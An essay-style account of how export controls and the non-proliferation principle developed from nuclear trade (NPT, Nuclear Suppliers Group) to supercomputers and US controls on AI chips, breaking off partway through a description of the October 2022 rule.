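# Sovereignty versus non-proliferation in the international control of emerging technologies

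## Export controls, sovereignty and the nuclear bargain

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. States use such rules to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from governments and groups they distrust. The practice rests on a long-standing part of sovereignty, a state's authority over what crosses its borders. Since the 1970s, however, the countries that sell nuclear goods have limited that authority by developing the principle that a supplier should allow a transfer only if satisfied that it will not help a dangerous capability spread. Governments later extended this non-proliferation principle from reactors and uranium to supercomputers, and the United States now controls exports of the chips used to train artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether a principle made for nuclear trade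 suits these other technologies, and most arguments on both sides draw on the nuclear case.

### What a licence is

Before shipping anything, an exporter, usually a company, applies to its own government, naming the item, the buyer and the intended use. Officials then approve the sale, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. Controlled items may not leave the European Union's customs territory without an authorisation, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London group that works on treaty verification. Emailing a listed design abroad also counts as an export.

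Most export controls use a list that describes each item by measurable properties, such as the strength of a steel or the precision of a machine tool. Anything that meets a description needs a licence, at least for some destinations. Companies can check the list to see which goods are controlled, but so can buyers, who may order a machine that falls just short of the threshold, or buy the parts and build the machine at home. End-use controls depend on what the item will be used for. An ordinary pump that appears on no list still needs a licence if the exporter knows, or officials warn, that it is going to a weapons programme. The weakness of these controls is that somebody has to find out what the buyer intends, which a buyer with a secret programme will lie about.

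Export control lists are hard to write because much of what weapons programmes buy is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A triggered spark gap, for example, is a very fast high-voltage switch that drives the shock waves in a hospital machine for breaking up kidney stones, but it can also fire the detonators of a nuclear bomb. Governments license exports of these switches case by case, because a ban would hurt hospitals and unrestricted trade would help bomb-makers.

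### Two claims of sovereignty

Both sides of the dispute appeal to sovereignty. Exporting states claim exporter's discretion, the right to decide for themselves what leaves their territory. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of 48 exporting governments, describes licensing decisions in every field of commerce as the "prerogative and right of all States" in its account of itself, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Other states claim equal access, arguing that because states are sovereign equals, each is entitled to acquire technology for peaceful use without discrimination.

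A state can exercise its discretion alone. Equal access is harder to satisfy, because a right to buy means little unless someone has a duty to sell. Equal access also covers developing technology at home, which is easier to satisfy because other states only need to refrain from interfering.

An exporter's discretion does not always favour control, because it covers decisions to sell as well as decisions to refuse. A government that approves a reactor sale over its allies' protests is also relying on that discretion. The non-proliferation principle limits the freedom to sell but not the freedom to refuse. A supplier's doubts can therefore defeat a would-be buyer's claim to access, even if the buyer has broken no rule.

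### The treaty, article by article

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, tried to settle these claims for one technology through a bargain. Its eleven articles, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divide the parties into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because each had made and exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

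Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, including allies, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

Under Article III.2, the treaty's export control, no party may provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing that material, unless the material comes under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA carries out. This condition on trade is fairly narrow. It covers neither design information nor dual-use equipment, as Argentina pointed out on the suppliers' behalf in a 2022 statement collected in the NPT Briefing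 Book's *Export Controls* (2026).

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they comply with Articles I and II. All parties also promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Equal access to nuclear energy therefore has a legal basis, though states have disagreed ever since about how far the promise obliges anyone to sell. Under Article VI, all parties must also negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

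The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the obligations of non-nuclear-weapon states more precisely than the promises made to them in return. These states must begin negotiating a safeguards agreement by a fixed date, and the agreement must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. Article VI sets no deadline beyond "an early date" for ending the arms race, and no inspector checks compliance with it. A state that renounced nuclear weapons therefore accepted duties that others can verify in exchange for promises of technology and disarmament that are much harder to enforce.

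Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets each party withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events, but the party itself judges whether they are grave enough. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

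Iranian politicians have also been debating withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reported that a member of parliament submitted an urgent proposal to leave in September 2026, arguing that after two rounds of attacks on Iran, membership brought the country only harm. A colleague on the national security committee answered that Iran would stay, on instructions from higher officials, and that the time to withdraw would be once it had a weapon. Supporters wanted to fast-track the bill, according to *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026). In mid-November, another member was still calling withdrawal a national demand, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). These are statements by legislators, not a government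 decision, but they illustrate a difficulty for suppliers. A reactor or an enrichment plant may run for decades, and the buyer can choose to abandon its treaty promises during that time.

### What safeguards check

Under Article III.1, the sole purpose of safeguards is to verify that non-nuclear-weapon states are not diverting nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. To track nuclear material, each of these states reports its stocks of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The states must accept safeguards on all such material in all their peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it came from. The treaty places no equivalent duty on the five nuclear-weapon states.

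Enrichment and reprocessing are sensitive because either can supply a power station or a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The treaty does not forbid parties to run plants for either process under inspection. Safeguards can detect missing material, but they cannot predict what a government will want in ten years, and they largely do not cover machine tools in ordinary factories. Since 1997, the IAEA has strengthened the system so that inspectors can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

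### From the treaty to the suppliers' clubs

Article III.2 left "especially designed or prepared" undefined. A supplier that read the phrase strictly would lose orders to one that read it loosely, so between 1971 and 1974 fifteen exporting states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a common reading "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to the committee's history in the NPT Briefing Book. The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, produced the first trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it "triggers" safeguards. A supplier may export listed goods to a state outside the treaty only if that state promises not to use them for explosives, accepts IAEA safeguards on the material involved, and applies the same safeguards condition to any re-export.

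In May 1974, before the committee had published its list, India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. But to the suppliers, it showed that a buyer could divert technology sold for peaceful purposes to other uses.

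In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began to meet in London. A second group was needed partly because France, a major seller, did not join the treaty until 1992 and would have been left out of an agreement among treaty members alone. By September 1977 the group had fifteen members and a text, which *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010) reproduces. Governments adopted the guidelines as national export policy, without a treaty to ratify. On 11 January 1978 several of them, including the Soviet Union, the United States, France and Japan, each sent the head of the IAEA a similar letter describing their policy, and the agency circulated the letters as *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978).

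The group then lay dormant until 1991, when Iraq's secret weapons programme prompted its revival. Iraq belonged to the NPT but had run the programme largely by buying dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build trigger-list equipment. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the United States of America* (2012), an earlier edition of the group's self-description, names Iraq as the major impetus for the changes that followed, while the 2026 edition mentions only "one state party". Meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the members added a second set of guidelines, covering dual-use goods, and tightened the first.

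### How the two sets of guidelines work

Part 1 covers the trigger list: nuclear material; reactors; plants for enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and heavy water; and related technology. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) sets out the conditions. The buyer's government must give a formal assurance that it will not use the goods in any nuclear explosive, must protect them physically, and must obtain the same assurances from anyone it transfers them to.

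Since 1992, the central condition of supply has been that a non-nuclear-weapon state must have an agreement with the IAEA placing all its peaceful nuclear material, present and future, under safeguards. This condition, known as full-scope safeguards, goes well beyond Article III.2. The treaty alone would allow a state outside it to buy a reactor, accept inspectors there, and run an uninspected programme elsewhere. The 1992 rule prohibits that sale, with narrow exceptions for safety and for older contracts. The parties to the treaty endorsed the condition at their 1995 conference.

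Part 1 also requires a buyer whose safeguards agreement ends to bring a new one into force covering the supplied items. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the buyer will not accept other checks, the supplier may ask for the goods back, though an enrichment plant could be hard to recover from an unwilling government. For enrichment and reprocessing, the guidelines add criteria that include treaty membership and a clean record with inspectors. Suppliers should also seek a binding promise that a plant they supply will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

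Part 2 covers dual-use items, about 65 of them in the first version. The categories in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* include industrial equipment, materials, and instruments for testing explosive devices. Under an earlier text of Part 2, *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, suppliers should refuse a sale for use in a nuclear explosive or in an uninspected fuel plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state, and more generally wherever there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion". An official judging that risk considers such things as:

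- whether the item suits its stated use, and whether that use suits the buyer;
- whether the buyer has obtained goods by secret or illegal means, or has diverted earlier purchases;
- whether the buyer's government belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty, keeps its obligations and supports non-proliferation.

The buyer must also sign a statement of how and where it will use the item. Officials block the export of a trigger-list item unless the buyer meets every condition, but they allow the export of a dual-use item unless they find a reason to stop it. The looser rule for dual-use items is unavoidable because most of the customers are ordinary factories and laboratories.

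### The Non-Proliferation Principle

Iraq had looked like a legitimate customer on paper because it belonged to the treaty and had safeguards in force, a problem that longer lists could not solve. In 1994 the suppliers added a paragraph to Part 1 of their guidelines, called the Non-Proliferation Principle. Under it, regardless of the other provisions, suppliers should authorise a trigger-list transfer "only when they are satisfied" that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. A later amendment extended this test to cover diversion to nuclear terrorism.

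The group presents this as a provision for "rare but important cases" in which a state's treaty membership does not guarantee that it shares the treaty's aims or will keep complying, but its logical effect is broader. Until 1994, a state that had joined the NPT, accepted full-scope safeguards and given the required assurances had met the general conditions of supply, and could argue that Article IV then entitled it to supply. After that, the supplier also had to be satisfied, and the paragraph sets no test for this, does not require the supplier to give reasons and provides no appeal.

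The Principle strengthens a supplier government's discretion to refuse an export, since its own doubts are reason enough. It also restrains a government that wants to sell, though that government applies the restraint itself.

In 2008 the group showed that membership was not strictly necessary either. After an agreement between the United States and India, it adopted a policy that permits supply to India's safeguarded civilian facilities, although India remains outside the NPT and keeps its nuclear weapons. In exchange, India separated its civilian and military plants, accepted inspection of the civilian ones, and agreed to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters of the non-proliferation principle can read this as a judgement about conduct, which is what the 1994 text calls for. A state that had renounced nuclear weapons to qualify for supply could just as well see it as favouritism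 towards a friendly country.

### Rules without legal force

The group describes its guidelines as "not legally-binding" in the 2026 IAEA circular, and they take effect only through each member's own licensing statutes. Members adopt changes by consensus, and each decides when to bring changes to the lists into force at home. The group has no secretariat, does not vote on licences and has no mechanism for limiting supply. Part 1 expressly reserves each supplier's right to add its own conditions. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has required all states to maintain export controls of some kind, but it does not require them to adopt these guidelines.

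Members stay roughly in step by sharing information. When one refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, which have undertaken not to approve such a transfer without consulting it first. This removes much of the incentive to undercut, because a government that wants to take the order must first explain itself to the one that turned it down. However, the guidelines impose no penalty on a member that consults and then sells anyway. In 2004, members also closed one gap in the lists by adopting a "catch-all" end-use control on unlisted nuclear-related goods that may be intended for a weapons programme.

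States outside the group have objected that it makes rules for them without their participation and tries to deprive them of the benefits of nuclear technology. The members answer that they usually cooperate, that they have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected programmes. They give no figures, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust. Even if refusals are rare, that would not settle the complaint about procedure, since the group would still be making rules without the states outside it.

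Exporting states have set up similar groups for other weapons. Each is an informal arrangement in which governments agree on common lists and apply them through national law.

| Supplier group | Began | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve chemical or biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Ballistic missiles and other unmanned systems able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
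| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms, and dual-use goods and technologies |

The Wassenaar Arrangement has by far the widest reach of the three, with a dual-use list that covers computers and electronics. But it too requires consensus, and disagreement among its members has stalled much of its recent work.

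## How nuclear rules came to cover computers, 1984 to 2021

A supercomputer is a general-purpose machine, unlike the reactors and enrichment plants on the nuclear suppliers' trigger list. The same computer that forecasts a monsoon can also run calculations for a bomb. In 1984, governments nevertheless began bringing computers, step by step, under rules modelled on the nuclear ones, and the United States was still adding to those rules in 2021.

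### Why weapon designers want fast computers

In an implosion bomb, explosives drive a shock wave inwards and squeeze a core of plutonium or enriched uranium until a runaway chain reaction begins. Designers need to know whether the core will be squeezed evenly and how materials will behave under pressures they cannot reproduce in a laboratory. They can explode a device and measure what happens, or write a program that divides the weapon into small cells and calculates the state of each cell at very short time intervals.

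Modeling a warhead's explosion in two dimensions instead of three saves time, but the result is never quite accurate. A complete three-dimensional model needs a computer of at least a million MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of a 1999 congressional report on China. Export rules in the 1990s used MTOPS to measure computer speed. A good personal computer in 1998 reached about 400 MTOPS. Fast computers also let designers run a model many times, changing one value at a time.

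A fast computer is of limited use to weapons designers without test data. Designers check a model by seeing whether it reproduces a real explosion, and they trust it less the further a new design departs from the tested ones. A country with a long record of tests can therefore manage with a modest computer, while one that wants to alter advanced warheads without testing needs a very powerful one. A country building its first bomb hardly needs a computer. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) reminded Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules.

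### The arrangement with Japan

The American company Cray Research released its first supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and by the early 1980s Japanese firms could make them too. In March 1984 senior American officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan. They reasoned that refusing to ship machines to the Soviet Union would achieve little if Soviet scientists could use one somewhere else.

The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of papers once classified secret, describes the resulting policy. Every foreign sale of a supercomputer would carry a clause denying access to Chinese nationals and to nationals of the countries embargoed by CoCom, a Western committee that had kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc since 1949. Only 109 American supercomputers then existed outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States, so officials could hope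 to keep track of each one. Japan had already turned down about three dozen visa applications under the policy.

The 1985 papers show that officials feared the Soviet military. They list nuclear weapons design as one sensitive use among several, alongside anti-submarine warfare and missile defence. The historians McLoughlin and Fergusson instead call the arrangement the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers explicitly for non-proliferation, and describe it as an addition to CoCom that covered sales to non-Communist countries. The arrangement did cover those sales, but the 1985 papers are better evidence of what officials wanted at the time.

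As in nuclear trade, the supplier's conditions still applied after the sale. A buyer in a sensitive country had to accept a safeguard plan. Typically, the manufacturer's technicians ran the machine in a separate, secure building and the buyer received only the results, according to Arquilla (1996), in *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*. The IAEA's inspections are also called safeguards, but no international agency took part in these plans, and the supplier's government set the terms. The system worked until the mid- to late 1980s, according to Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. Early supercomputers were large, few in number and dependent on the maker's engineers, so a buyer could hardly acquire or run one in secret.

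### From the Soviet bloc to the next nuclear states

As the Cold War ended, attention moved to countries that might build nuclear weapons next. In 1989 the United States refused Cray a licence to sell computers to Israel's Technion university because of research done there, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. An article in The Washington Post (1990) opposed computer sales to Brazil, Israel and India, arguing that Third World tyrants with missiles and bombs were "fast replacing the Soviets" as the main threat to American cities. Senator John Glenn worried that a government could now acquire an arsenal without exploding or even assembling a device.

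In 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, an end-use control that required exporters to apply for a licence whenever the Commerce Department warned that a buyer might want an item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles. Officials could therefore block the export of a computer of any speed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later reported that computers the United States had licensed for Iraq in 1988 may have been used to design nuclear weapons.

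The nuclear rationale became official in June 1991, when the United States and Japan concluded new talks on their arrangement. According to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991), both governments wanted controls "for the purpose of preventing the proliferation" of nuclear weapons and missiles. They defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS. Countries that posed a proliferation concern, such as those outside the NPT, would have to accept strict safeguards and might be refused altogether. The two suppliers would consult each other before each sale to these countries.

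These terms closely resemble the nuclear suppliers' rules, including consultation between sellers. Arquilla wrote that a later version of the policy "flows from" nuclear and missile controls, because it tried to allow peaceful uses while sorting buyers into "tame" and "rogue" states.

### From 195 to 2,000 MTOPS

By 1993 ordinary engineering workstations had passed 195 MTOPS, so their makers needed supercomputer licences for them. The American Electronics Association compared a mid-range workstation to "a Lego set", complaining that a customer could turn it into a supercomputer by fitting a board with faster processors. Computer companies had lobbied hard on the issue during the 1992 election campaign. In September 1993 the new Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS and ended most controls on computers below 195.

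According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Japan protested that Washington had acted alone, and Japan would accept a limit of no more than 1,500 MTOPS. Johnston instead credits the lower figure to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which opposed the change. The two explanations are compatible. The working limit remained 1,500 MTOPS until 1996.

### The four tiers

President Clinton announced a second relaxation in October 1995, and it took effect the following January. It placed every country in one of four tiers, each with its own limits on computer speed. The GAO set out these limits in a September 1998 review, *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls*.

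| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related customers; above 7,000 for anyone |
| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | A near-total embargo |

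Officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria. Several matched what nuclear suppliers ask about a buyer, such as whether it has an active weapons programme, belongs to non-proliferation regimes and runs effective export controls. Another was a country's overall relations with the United States, a foreign policy criterion that gave the exporter more discretion.

Under the 1996 rules, exporting a 5,000 MTOPS computer to a tier 3 country required a licence if the customer was a weapons laboratory, but not if it was a bank. Exporters had to decide for themselves which kind of customer they had. Licence approvals fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

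The administration justified the new limits with a Stanford University study it had commissioned. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The GAO found no empirical evidence behind these figures. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military customers at 2,000 if machines below 4,000 were already impossible to control. The Stanford researchers had also been asked to assess what countries of concern could do with such machines, but did not because the government did not collect the data. Their sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), took as a premise that controls are sensible only if some country of concern has the scientific and military skills to use the computers, and if the computers have features that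 make control possible.

### American machines in Russian weapons laboratories

In 1996 Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy tried to buy supercomputers from Hewlett-Packard and IBM. The minister, Viktor Mikhailov, admitted in a letter that the Hewlett-Packard machine would help "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The U.S. government refused both sales. In February 1997 Mikhailov announced that the ministry had obtained American supercomputers anyway for the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70.

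The seller was Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray the year before. It had shipped the machines without a licence and said the Russians had told it the computers were for environmental science. At about 4,500 MTOPS, they could legally be sold to a civilian customer but not to this one, whose website made clear that it worked on nuclear explosives. Johnston reports that the machines could have reached 9,000 MTOPS or more if linked together.

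IBM machines reached another Russian weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations, one for each computer by the GAO's count, and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. China was also a concern. At a 1997 hearing, a U.S. senator counted 46 American supercomputers there. Press reports that June put the number in the hundreds, because Chinese buyers had ordered machines of about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit, and then added processor boards.

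Congress responded with a law that Clinton signed on 18 November 1997 after twice threatening a veto. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* describes three changes, all of which concerned machines above 2,000 MTOPS going to tier 3:

- Exporters had to announce each unlicensed sale in advance, and government departments had ten days to review it. An objection from any of them meant that the exporter needed a licence.
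- The president had to give Congress 180 days' notice before changing the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, and 120 days' notice before changing the list of countries.
- The Commerce Department had to check on every such computer after delivery.

These checks were much weaker than the IAEA's measurements of nuclear material. A visitor can confirm that a computer is there, but scientists at the US weapons laboratories told the GAO that a user can easily hide what it is running. Finding out would take experts, money and access to the computer's internal data.

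No treaty obliged a buyer to let American inspectors check the computers it had imported. China allowed no checks until it reached an agreement with the United States in June 1998. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results instead of admitting American inspectors. States that accepted IAEA inspectors had not thereby agreed to let the United States inspect computers. An exporting state was free to demand access as a condition of sale, but it could not enforce that demand on another state's territory.

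The thresholds soon rose despite the tighter law. By March 2002 exporters could ship a computer of up to 190,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country without an individual licence. Two years later most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, well above what had counted as a supercomputer in 1996.

### Who would gain, and at what speeds

Congress had also wanted to know how the computers could help foreign weapons programmes. The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, finished a study of the question in June 1998, two and a half years after the administration had relaxed the rules. According to the GAO's summary of the study in its other review, *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998), the benefit depended on how complex a weapon was and, even more, on how much good test data a country had.

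China stood to gain the most, especially under a ban on all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before, because both had data from their nuclear tests in May 1998. Russia would gain less, since it had already tested so much, though computers could add to its confidence in its stockpile. A new nuclear state would probably be able to make only rudimentary weapons, "for which personal computers are adequate".

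The next year, the House Select Committee published more detailed estimates of the speeds, in MTOPS, that different kinds of weapons work would require.

| Test data | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and ageing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
| Some | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| None | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | More than 1,000,000 |

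The committee placed India and Pakistan in the middle of the table, which agrees with the Energy Department. It placed North Korea, which had not yet conducted any tests, at the bottom left. A 1998 personal computer would only just have reached that range, so the claim that a personal computer was adequate holds for the simplest designs and less clearly for others. Even so, the whole range was below the 7,000 MTOPS that a civilian buyer in tier 3 could import without a licence.

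These findings are hard to reconcile with the purpose announced in 1991, since a supercomputer does little to help a new country get the bomb. Arquilla had predicted in 1996 that the relaxed policy would do less to create new nuclear states than to help existing ones refine their weapons undetected. Controls on computers could still slow that refinement, which is a reasonable aim, though different from the one announced in 1991.

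There was hardly any evidence about how countries would use computers to develop other weapons. Defense Department officials called high-performance computing essential to modern warfare, while Commerce Department officials thought computing power was secondary for many military purposes. Neither department could tell the GAO how particular countries would use the machines, or at what speeds, to develop missiles or chemical, biological or conventional weapons.

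### India's Crays and the Param

India was the hardest case for the supercomputer regime because it had conducted a nuclear test in 1974 and was not in the NPT. In the mid-1980s it asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 to study the monsoon. The US government considered the machine too powerful, and India settled for the single-processor XMP-14. The two governments signed an agreement in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due in Washington. The price was $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

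The machine went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi and stayed under American security until 1994. The safeguard plan seems to have worked. In 1992 the Indian press reported that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and on surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the refusal as proof that its precautions were sound. The Indian articles complained of "American highhandedness".

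A second order did not go through. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials spent two years arguing over how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. The computer stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where engineers used its parts for testing (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). By then its technology was eleven years old and nobody else wanted it.

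India had meanwhile spent $10 million building its own supercomputer, the Param. Its engineers linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers and divided each problem among them, instead of designing one very fast processor. A Param cost about $350,000, and by 1993 it had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. The engineers had succeeded within three years, and India was selling Params from 1991, so the work must have begun around 1988, before the Bangalore order stalled. The refusal of the XMP-24 is therefore more likely to have prompted the project than the second dispute, which is often credited with it.

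American exporters thought the government's handling of the affair had harmed American interests. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called it "a horror story" for both trade and non-proliferation. Cray had lost the sale and now faced a new competitor. India had a computer with no conditions attached, which it could use in its nuclear programme or sell to Iran, Iraq or Libya.

Opponents of the sale saw the same events as a success. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigned against such exports, said that India's need to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". Others told Johnston that the delay, which they put at four years, had held back India's covert weapons work. They added that India had evidently built a supercomputer because it could not buy an equivalent elsewhere, so American firms had not lost the market to a foreign rival.

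Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered. American officials estimated its speed at about 2,000 MTOPS, but India refused to let them test it, and they noted that it ran on American microprocessors. It was hard to use because customers had to adapt their programs to it. An engineer who had moved from the Param project to Cray's new owner said that it gave inexact results on weather forecasts, though the project's director, V. P. Bhatkar, disputed this. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reported that in 1996 the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, had a supercomputer of its own but still wanted a Cray for its fastest work. This is fairly good evidence that American export refusals had disadvantaged India to some extent.

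The exporters probably exaggerated the commercial damage. India had sold only about 30 Params by 1996, four of them abroad, and American companies told the GAO in 1998 that they had lost no sales in tier 3 to foreign manufacturers. The claim about delaying India's bomb is weak too. It came from an official Johnston did not name, and if the Energy Department was right about test data, India had little data for a supercomputer to use before May 1998 beyond the results of a single explosion. The delay may have mattered more for missiles, which need no nuclear tests. But the delay did not last, because in 1996 the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

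For Indians the dispute was also about equal access. Bhatkar thought that Washington did not want India to have a supercomputer industry. India was outside the NPT, so it could not appeal to the treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and no treaty guaranteed access to computers. India instead developed its own supercomputers.

### The Tianhe machines and after

In February 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs dual-use export controls, added four Chinese institutions to its Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. One of the four was the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers with American processors. The others were the computing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS said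 it believed the two supercomputers were being used for "nuclear explosive activities", but gave no details. Tianhe-2 was then the fastest computer in the world, and the US government refused Intel a licence to supply the chips for an upgrade.

This control depended on the buyer and the intended use, not on a speed limit. The same Intel processors could still go to other Chinese customers. In that respect it followed the end-use approach of 1990 more than the tiers of 1996.

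The aim had also shifted from the one announced in 1991. China was already a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so refusing it computers could not prevent a new nuclear power from emerging. The treaty does not forbid China to improve its warheads, and the ban on explosive uses in the nuclear suppliers' guidelines applies to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States was using the language of non-proliferation to hold back an existing arsenal, and its right to do so came from its own discretion as an exporter. The change was not sudden, since China and Russia had been in tier 3 from the start and the Energy Department had named China as the country with the most to gain.

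China soon had a faster machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on processors designed in China and took first place in the world ranking in June 2016. In June 2019 BIS listed five more organisations, including Sugon, a leading supercomputer maker, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belonged to the Chinese military. This time officials stressed the computers' military customers and China's effort to build exascale machines, capable of a billion billion operations a second.

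In April 2021 BIS added seven more Chinese organisations to its Entity List, including the chip designer Phytium and four national supercomputing centres. It accused them of building supercomputers for China's military, for its "destabilizing" military modernisation, or for programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons were again one reason among several for the controls, as in 1985. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls beyond named Chinese laboratories to cover advanced chips going anywhere in China.

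## How the United States controls AI chips and models today

Under the October 2022 rule, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China, whether the Chinese buyer was a video game maker or a weapons institute. BIS has rewritten the chip rules several times since, most recently in November 2026. The government has also applied export controls to two AI models.

### The October 2022 rule

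In its preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) argued that China was using advanced computers to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems, monitor its citizens and design weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS cited an American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and mentioned the computing needed "to model nuclear explosions". But it placed the new controls under a broader legal category, "regional stability", rather than nuclear non-proliferation.

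BIS justified controlling exports to all of China by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of removing the barriers between civilian research and the arms industry. Earlier end-use controls generally applied only when an exporter knew that a sale would help a weapons programme, and military-civil fusion made that hard to know. The nuclear suppliers' 1994 principle also lets a supplier refuse a sale because of doubt, but the supplier judges a particular transfer, whereas BIS applied its doubt to nearly every Chinese customer at once.

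The rule had four main parts:

- Exporters needed a licence to send chips above a certain performance, or computers containing them, to China. Officials would normally refuse, under what BIS calls a presumption of denial.
- Exporters also needed a licence for many lesser items if they knew that the items would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined this as a machine capable of 100 million billion 64-bit operations a second in a space of 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.
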